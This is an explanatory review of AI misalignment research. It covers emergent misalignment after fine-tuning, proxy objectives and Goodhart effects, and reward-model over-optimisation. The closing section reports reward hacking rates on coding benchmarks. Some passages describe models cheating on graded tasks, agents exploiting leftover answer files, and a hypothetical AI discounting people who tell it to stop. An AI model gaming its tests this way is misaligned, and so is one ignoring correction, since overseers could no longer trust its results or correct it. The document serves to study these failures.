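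Their results also show that a single misalignment rate can miss differences in behaviour. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from Betley's work that most researchers have used, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

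All of these experiments measure behaviour, mostly written answers, and none measures V. An answer that recommends a hitman is a bad sign, but nobody acted on it in the experiment. A polite and well-meant plan could do far more damage if someone carried it out. A sudden drop in refusals is evidence that a small change in weights can change behaviour sharply, but the effect on the world would depend on what people let the model do.

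### Shifts in the activations

Wang and colleagues looked in GPT-4o's activations for what connects insecure code to advice about a husband. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote.

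The most powerful feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The researchers had to limit how strongly they steered the models to keep incoherent answers at or below 10 per cent. As with the cat detector, pushing a feature very far does not simply produce a purer example of the concept.

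Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. The bad answers in the fine-tuning data are more likely when the model acts as a character who gives bad advice, so training strengthens that character, along with the rest of its behaviour. Because the same sort of character produces both flawed code and contempt for human life, the two may be close in the model's representation, even though people would not think of them as similar.

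Later experiments support parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models. This made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains, domination and the harmful use of power.

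*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the original directions to an unmodified model caused misalignment that grew with the amount added, which seems more like a gradual change than a jump.

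Wang and colleagues' results on mixed datasets are another sign that change inside a model can be gradual even when its behaviour seems to switch. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes the persona explanation and argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation. The researchers used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model's answers tended to be more harmful for prompts closer to that centre. Over twelve combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. They found no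 such pattern when they prompted a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it.

One would expect this if learning carries over between similar codes. The figure probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best-performing layer of the network. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation.

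Li and colleagues also question whether there is one general direction of misalignment. The directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Format mattered too, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

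By contrast, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) suggests that misalignment in different fields shares a mechanism. When a small set of weights linked to misalignment in one field was removed before any fine-tuning, fine-tuning in other fields produced less misalignment. The two findings could both be true if harmful training in different fields affects some of the same weights but moves the activations in different directions. Either way, how far a change in behaviour spreads depends partly on distances within the network's learned representation, which people would not easily guess.

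### Whether language models weaken the fragility claim

Today's language models describe human values well. When asked whether a surgeon may operate on a patient who has refused, a model usually answers no and explains why. This seems to resolve part of the old worry about specifying human values, since nobody had to write a complete list of them and risk leaving out consent.

Some people took emergent misalignment as good news. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Yudkowsky and others speculated that good training might spread as widely as bad training does. Developers could never teach a model every good thing, but a few examples might be enough to strengthen a general concept of the good that it had already learned from human writing. The drawback, according to the post, is that such a model would also be easy to spoil.

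Learned behavior does not always spread so widely. Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on tasks that would be graded, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved there too once the researchers told it that its answer would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. Good habits may also stay within one type of situation, as these bad ones did.

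Another objection is that describing values is different from recognising what they apply to. In a later online discussion, one commenter said that the fragility problem had always seemed clearest for a machine that acts in the physical world. To follow a rule against hurting people, the machine has to recognise people, even if technology radically changes them and their surroundings. A model could explain the rule perfectly and still fail to recognise a person.

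The commenter allowed that turning everything into text first might be enough. Another participant was fairly optimistic about this and doubted that human values contain much that words leave out. The Gemini results give some reason for caution, because models that write fluently about animals and plants still grouped pictures of them differently from people. But those models were judging similarity, with no moral question involved, and a model might do better if asked directly whether a picture showed a person.

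The first commenter also thought that a machine acting in the world would need values closer to ours than a chatbot would. If the same AI, with the same slightly wrong values, ran as a chatbot and then as a robot, the robot would have many more ways to act, and so more chances to reach a state where its values conflict with ours.

The optimist replied that this would matter little if AI systems reliably followed instructions and accepted correction, which seemed achievable. The first commenter agreed that a system can be safe without sharing all human values, but thought its values have to match ours more closely the more independently it acts. The commenter was especially worried about systems that rely on vision, since their learned values might contain errors much like adversarial examples, and those errors could lead the systems to do things people would never endorse.

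## Proxies that leave out something people value

An AI system can recognise everything people care about and still do great harm if its objective leaves some of those things out. Money, time and land are limited, so a system maximising a proxy scores higher when it takes resources from things the proxy omits and spends them on things the proxy counts. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system optimising only some variables will often set the rest to extreme values. He wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and compared this to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

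### A model of an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe a state of the world by a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that people value, such as health or free time. V rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Every feature takes resources to provide, and only states whose total resource use stays within a fixed limit are possible. Each feature also has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach.

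The proxy U depends on only some of the features and increases with each of them. Starting from the present state, the system moves the world through possible states until U is as high as it can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about how the system does this.

Their example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers count only revenue and quality of engagement.

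Suppose the features start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, and none can fall below zero. V is then 18. If the system moves all four to 5, V rises to 20, its highest possible value. But U, the sum of the first two, is only 10 there, so the system keeps raising the first two features until they reach about 7.07 and the others reach zero. U and V are then both about 14.1, which leaves people worse off than when they started. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated this proxy, V also rose and then fell, and it ended below its starting level whichever two features they counted.

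### Why the system sacrifices what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a state with the highest possible U, every uncounted feature is at its lower bound. Suppose one were still above its lower bound. The system could lower that feature slightly, which would leave U unchanged and free some resources, then raise U by spending those resources on a counted feature. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible U.

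V plays no part in this argument, so the result holds however much people care about the uncounted feature. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that the result also covers a proxy people choose only because it usually goes along with what they want. A school may care about education but measure test scores. The two normally rise together, but a system that maximises scores will eventually raise them by taking time and money from any part of education that the tests don't measure. The optimisation itself removes the correlation. This is one way extremal Goodhart can arise, since the proxy looked reliable in all the ordinary states where people checked it.

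But driving a feature to its minimum is not always bad. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, in which x + y can be at most 5 and V is x + 2y. The proxy includes only y. Each unit of x that the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which people value twice as much. If neither feature can be negative, the system ends at x = 0 and y = 5, which is also the best state for people. Whether an incomplete proxy does harm therefore depends on how much people lose when the omitted features reach their minimum, compared with how much they gain from the others.

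### A worked example: happiness and beauty

In Neth's main example, x is happiness, y is beauty, and V is x + y. Neither can be negative, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before, so dividing resources equally is best. In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32, which makes V about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so people tell the system to maximise happiness alone.

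If the world starts at (3, 3), V is 6 and that state uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of resources, leaving 4 unused. The table shows one path the system could take from there.

| Step | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spend the unused resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Reduce beauty to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Reduce beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Reduce beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

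People benefit while the system still has unused resources. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty, and each further unit of beauty lost adds less happiness. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but a hard maximiser still does it because U goes up.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, V is 4. The same proxy takes the system to the same final state, worth 4.25, so people end up slightly better off. The system may pass through (4, 2), worth 6, on the way, and stopping there would have left them much better off.

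Neth distinguishes two ways of measuring the loss. The first, which researchers often call *regret*, compares the outcome with the best possible state, and is about 2.4 from either starting point. The second compares the outcome with the starting state, and gives a loss of 1.75 from (3, 3) but a gain of 0.25 from (2, 2). Regret helps people decide whether a better objective is worth the effort of finding it. If finding and maximising V itself used up less than about 2.4 units of value, it would leave people better off than maximising happiness alone.

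V has no jumps or steep slopes in this example. Moving any distance d changes it by at most about 1.41 × d, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with a small L. The system may also represent beauty with complete accuracy. It does harm because it moves the world a long way in a direction that the proxy ignores. Improving its representation would not help unless someone also added beauty to the proxy. Even a proxy that includes every feature can weight them wrongly, as Cross and colleagues show.

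### When people end up worse off than they started

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off. Neth calls their condition *Compactness*. For every level of V, the set of states that are worth at least that much and that the cost limit allows (ignoring the lower bounds) must be compact, meaning that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Roughly speaking, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

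The happiness and beauty example meets this condition. The cost limit keeps each feature below about 4.32, so a state worth at least 4 cannot have either feature below −0.32. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that Compactness holds if putting more resources into any one feature brings diminishing benefits, given some further assumptions about how costs and benefits add up.

They prove that Compactness is exactly the condition needed for every incomplete proxy to push V down to any level, however low, if an uncounted feature can fall far enough. For example, Compactness ensures that, among all possible states worth at least 4, one has the highest U. But the system can reach a higher U than that by lowering an uncounted feature further and using the resources this frees. Every state with such a high U is worth less than 4, so the system ends up in one of those.

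Neth objects that this condition is too weak to guarantee a decline, because uncounted features may be unable to fall that far. Compactness holds whether the world starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2), but people gain if it starts at (2, 2), because beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, the final state would be worth about 3.29, and people would lose from either start. If it could fall to −10, the final state would be worth about −5.68. The theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, but the real bounds may be higher.

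Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it rules out any V that has a lowest possible value. Surely a proxy can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state can be worth less than 0, then every state within the cost limit is worth at least 0, and since Compactness leaves out the lower bounds on features, this set extends to infinity. For example, Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. People rank the states in the same order as before, and the proxy still leads to the same bad corner, but Compactness no longer holds.

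Neth proposes two other conditions, which both take the actual lower bounds into account.

*Minimal Balance* requires that in every state where V is as high as possible, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum. A system that maximises the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its minimum, so it can't reach any of the best states. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, with the proxy representing only some of them. Minimal Balance then means a good agreement would leave something for the people without a representative. The condition guarantees some regret, but people may still end up better off than they are now.

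*Actual Balance* holds when some uncounted feature is currently above its minimum and losing it completely would make things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Since the system drives that feature to its minimum, V must eventually fall below its starting level. In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not for one at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

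| Condition | From (3, 3) | From (2, 2) | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Holds | Holds | V would fall as low as one likes if an uncounted feature could fall far enough |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds | The outcome is worse than the best possible state |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails | The outcome is worse than the starting state |

Neth thinks Actual Balance is often plausible. He gives the example of a university department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. The department might be better off publishing many more papers that were each slightly less significant. But if the papers had no significance at all, it would be worse off than it is today, however many it published.

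His conditions also assume less about V. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than the present one, so people who doubt that human value can be given exact numbers can still accept both.

A ranking of states can't show how large a loss is. On Neth's scale from 0 to 1, the move from (3, 3) to the final state lowers V only from 0.998 to 0.986. If V were x multiplied by y, the same move would lower it from 9 to 0. Actual Balance holds in both cases. The fragility thesis is about large losses, so it needs a further claim about how the features combine. In Yudkowsky's boredom example, they combine more like multiplication than addition.

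Whether Actual Balance holds also depends on how much an AI system can achieve. Suppose new technology raises the resource limit in the example from 20 to 100. Maximising happiness alone then leads to a state worth about 6.63, which is better than the value of 6 that people have at (3, 3). But the best possible state is now worth about 11.29, so regret grows from 2.4 to about 4.7. This outcome would resemble Grace's slightly disappointing utopia, but with a large shortfall. If V were x multiplied by y, the extra resources would not help, because the final state would still contain no beauty.

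### Speed, scarcity and control

All these results cover where the system ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. The path in the table benefits people at first, but another system might start at (3, 3) and immediately move to (3.1, 0), which would raise U by 0.1 and lower V from 6 to 3.1. Both systems are heading for the same final state, but only the first gives people time to notice the decline and change the proxy or stop the system. Predicting the speed would require further assumptions about how the system searches.

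The outcome also depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising its proxy unless people specify that proxy in astronomical detail. It also finds that even a proxy with little detail can improve on the present if people limit the agent's capabilities enough, though they would still have to find the right proxy and the right limit.

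The minimisation theorem also assumes that every feature takes up resources the system could use elsewhere. This is often false, at least up to a point. A factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep workers fairly healthy, because sick workers produce less. But the owner has no reason to protect their health beyond the level that helps production, and may have no reason to protect it at all if machines replace them.

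When a feature left out of the proxy can be provided without lowering the proxy score, optimizing the proxy may neither encourage nor discourage it. *The Policy Cliff* describes a language model that is rewarded in training for correct answers, although its users also want it to follow their other instructions. If the model can answer correctly whether or not it follows those instructions, the reward may be equally high either way, so the model has no incentive to follow or break them. If following them takes extra effort and the training also rewards short answers, the two goals compete, and the model has an incentive to ignore the instructions.

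A system also can't minimise a feature it doesn't control. Neth accepts that outside events might keep an omitted feature above its minimum, but thinks it unwise to rely on this, since those events could just as easily make the proxy less reliable. As a system gains control over more of the world, it can take resources from more of the things its proxy omits.

Finally, the model assumes that the system raises U as far as possible. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah praised the paper for formalising several important ideas, including that features left out of an objective tend to end up at extreme values. But he doubted that real AI systems will maximise expected utility in the world by default, though he said this was probably a minority view. If he is right, a system whose objective leaves out something people value might still stop well before using up every resource that supports that thing.

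## When selection favours the proxy's errors

A proxy can include everything people value, be right on average, and still mislead anyone who picks the option with the highest score. Some scores are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest-scoring option is more likely to have a score that is too high.

The same thing happens in auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids an estimate that is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The winner probably overestimated, an effect auction theorists call the *winner's curse*.

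Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* describes a similar effect, the *optimiser's curse*, in an agent that chooses among its own estimates. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by about $2. Another five would each lose $20, and its estimates of these are typically off by about $100. If the errors follow bell curves, the highest estimate among the five losing actions averages about $96. The agent will choose a losing action roughly nine times in ten, even though none of its estimates is biased.

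Yudkowsky coined the term *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. An agent that maximises U tends to end up in states where U is higher than V, even without trying to exploit the difference. The problem should get worse as AI systems become more capable, because a system that considers more options will find larger overestimates.

One remedy is to trust uncertain estimates less. If the agent knew what actions are usually worth and how noisy each estimate was, it would greatly reduce the $96 figure before comparing it with the others. Arbital objects that this works only if the agent is right about both. A search through enough options will find the places where the agent is wrong.

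Another idea is to have the AI treat U as its current estimate of some formal target T, which it learns more about over time. Learning brings U closer to T, but doesn't reduce any difference between T and V. For example, suppose T defines human values as whatever human brains most want. An AI that fully understood the brain might conclude that it should give everyone heroin. By then it would be certain about T, so it would no longer treat people shouting "stop" as evidence that it had made a mistake.

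### Errors that follow a bell curve

How much damage selection does depends on the kind of error. The simplest model, which describes regressional Goodhart, is

U = V + error

where the error is unrelated to V. If V and the error both follow bell curves with mean 0, then

average V among options with score U = U × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of the error)

Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread. When the true value and the proxy's error both have variance 1, only about one option in 90,000 scores 6 or higher. An option that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. Someone who expected 6 will be disappointed, but 3 is still much better than the average option, which is worth 0.

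The larger the variance of the error, the more a high score overstates the true value on average. If the variance is 4, options that score 6 have an average true value of only 1.2. But Garrabrant pointed out that choosing the highest score is still the best strategy in this case, however large the variance.

The proxy becomes less informative among the top options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between U and V among the options with the highest scores. With bell-curve distributions, this correlation falls extremely slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this outcome *benign* because V keeps rising even as the correlation disappears. They show that V also keeps rising when V and the error are correlated, provided V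 varies more than the error.

### Errors with a heavy tail

The result can be very different if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose half of all options are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and we keep only those that score above some threshold. The table compares a bell-curve error with variance 1 to a heavy-tailed error of similar spread, which exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

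| Score must exceed | Average V, bell-curve error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.58 |
| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.51 |

A good option needs an error above 9 to score above 10, while a bad option needs an error above 10. Under the bell curve, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so almost every option that passes is good. Under the heavy tail, it is only 1.37 times as likely, so passing the threshold is weak evidence about V. In the heavy-tailed case, moderate selection still helps a lot, but very strict selection is hardly better than choosing at random.

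El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a V that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also show that U and V can become negatively correlated among the top options. In the example above, the bad options that pass a threshold of 10 average a score of 15, while the good ones average 14.5, so choosing higher scores within that group would slightly favour the bad options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four outcomes by what happens to V as selection on U gets stricter.

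| Outcome | What happens to V | When it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | V rises to its maximum and U stays informative | V has a heavy tail and the error a light one |
| Benign | V rises to its maximum, but its correlation with U falls to zero | Both have light tails, as with two bell curves |
| Weak | The average of V stays below some level short of its maximum | V has a light tail and the error a heavy one |
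| Strong | V falls to its minimum | V has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and the largest errors occur where V is low |

The first three rows assume that the error is unrelated to V. If the error and V both have heavy tails, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier.

The two papers define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak when the correlation among top options is near zero and strong when it is negative. The heavy-tailed example is strong by their definition but weak by the 2025 definition, because V returns to its average and does not fall to its minimum.

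The division into light and heavy tails is also rough. Exponential errors are usually classed as light-tailed, although large values are more common than under a bell curve. With an exponential error whose mean is 1, good options would make up 73 per cent of those that passed any threshold above 1, so stricter selection would neither help nor harm. This matches El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof for an evenly spread V.

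Strong Goodhart, in the 2025 sense, is much worse for people because selection actively picks out low values of V. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which V cannot fall below zero and the error tends to be larger when V is small. For scores above a high threshold m, the average V is then roughly

(η / m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error, and a larger b means a lighter tail. If η is 1 and the threshold is 10, the average V is about 0.01 when b is 3, and 0.001 when b is 4. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse here, whereas it helps when the error is unrelated to V.

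El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which strict enough selection makes the average V arbitrarily low. At every level of V, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. Measuring the error's mean and variance at every level of V would therefore not reveal the danger.

They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If U and V have correlation ρ over all options, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may do more harm than good. For a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49 per cent. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule can be far too cautious. In one of their examples, where V also had a heavy tail, selection did harm only when it kept about one option in four million, although the rule gives a limit of about one in 256.

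A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such errors might arise in practice. A system recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this shift but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the best proxy score scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as strong evidence about real systems, but they suggest that feedback between a system and its users could produce heavy-tailed errors.

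Which remedies work also depends on whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed that a standard penalty on how far training changes a model can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed.

### How this differs from extremal Goodhart

In those of these models where the error doesn't depend on V, the relationship between U and V is the same everywhere. A score of 100 contains the same kind of error as a score of 1, and the problem arises only from selecting the options with the largest errors. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship itself changes in unfamiliar states. For example, Robert Wadlow's height was measured correctly, but at that height being taller no longer made someone better at basketball.

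Measuring again can reveal a chance error. In the bell-curve example, if an option scored 6 and someone measured it again with a fresh error, the second score would average 3. But measuring Wadlow again would give the same height, so a coach would have to watch him play to discover that he would not be a great basketball player.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a link that fails in rare cases. A language model can give three answers to a question:

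| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks the two common answers, so it looks reliable in ordinary use. But C, the worst answer, has the highest score.

In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one answer and rises to 0.84 with five, mainly because the model is now likely to produce A at least once. It drops to 0.73 with 20 answers, and to 0.47 with 100 because C has probably appeared by then. The average proxy score rises with each increase in n.

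In *over-optimisation*, the true value rises at first, then falls as the proxy continues to improve. A heavy-tailed error can produce the same pattern, so the shape of the curve alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its score is the proxy. The true value is harder to measure, because researchers would have to ask people to judge a very large number of answers.

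Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Some runs used best-of-n and others used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

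The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far optimisation had moved the model's answers from their original distribution. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, and took its square root, d. The gain in gold score was then

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

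Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, when n is about 1,400. Halving β would double the peak gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

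Larger proxy models gave better results, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its answers started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller model's, so it showed no sign of exploiting the proxy more, but the researchers compared only two sizes.

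Bell-curve errors alone could not have caused the gold score to decline, because it would then have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to reward length even beyond the point where it helps. They compare this to a proxy that leaves out some features. They acknowledge that errors with another distribution could also explain a decline, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

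The experiments also measure only the gap between two reward models. The gold model is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgment, and any mistakes that both models share would not appear in the results.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the measure of true quality was again an AI model.

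### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

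The rule comes from a model in which the true values of answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The highest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others, so no method can gain more than the best of those answers would. Allowing more divergence than the data can support risks over-optimisation, so K should grow only as fast as log M.

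To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1 per cent. The rule still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels.

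These results are strong evidence that the benefit of extra data grows very slowly. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the same proxy. The square root did significantly better for the larger proxies, however. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human judgements or by training a language model against the proxy.

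Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always reduce the true value. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the options that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still perfect, so best-of-n works as it should. It also describes other work in which the true value can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

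### How often decline occurs, and why

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for over-optimisation in small artificial worlds where the true reward is known exactly, such as grids that an agent has to cross. For each world, they created a true reward and proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

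They explain this geometrically, representing each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state. All possible behaviours form a shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a direction in which behaviour can improve. Optimisation moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a side. The point then slides along that side, which still increases the proxy but may lead away from the true goal.

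For example, suppose V = x − y/2 and U = x + y/2, where x can't exceed 1 and y can't exceed 2. An optimiser that starts at (0, 0) and climbs U by the steepest path first reaches the boundary x = 1 at (1, 0.5).

| Position | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the side, (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Slides to the corner, (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Since x can't increase further, the optimiser can raise U only by increasing y, which lowers V. The example has no randomness or heavy tail. The happiness and beauty example works similarly, with the resource limit acting as a curved side.

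This explanation also suggests when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that one believes could separate the directions of the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues' *early-stopping* rule ends optimisation when

gain in U per unit of distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain in U

In the example, the angle θ is about 53 degrees, so sin θ is 0.8. The steepest possible gain is about 1.12 per unit of distance, so the limit is about 0.89. The optimiser gains 1.12 per unit on its way to the side but only 0.5 along it, so the rule stops it when it reaches the side, where V is 0.75.

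The rule prevented a decline in all their experiments, and they prove that it always does so if θ is large enough. But it has to stop optimisation before any reward within θ of the proxy would fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule offers no guarantee if the true reward is further from the proxy than θ. Applying it to a large system would require estimating how often the system takes each action in each state, which can take a lot of computation and be inaccurate.

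### Recent training runs

Over-optimisation also occurs with newer kinds of reward, such as scoring answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained this way on medical questions and tested on a separate, harder set. Its score on that set peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its proxy score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the corresponding score fell by 22 percentage points from its peak.

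*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger loss in a model trained on legal reasoning. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points over training. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before, and improved on only 4. Meanwhile, its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work.

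The decline began early, with accuracy on a smaller test set dropping from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, far less than the 6 that best-of-n reaches at n = 1,000. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues had already warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

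### Agents that find flaws in their tests

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Some recent AI agents do look for flaws in how they are scored. Raising a score by exploiting such a flaw is called *reward hacking*. For example, a coding agent might find the answer to a task in files that its testers forgot to remove.

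Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined passing attempts at several tests for AI agents. They confirmed a case of reward hacking only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method and that the method had affected, or was meant to affect, the result. The table shows their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Of the tasks that the models passed, it counts those where at least one passing attempt involved reward hacking.

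| Model | Developer | Tasks | Share with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
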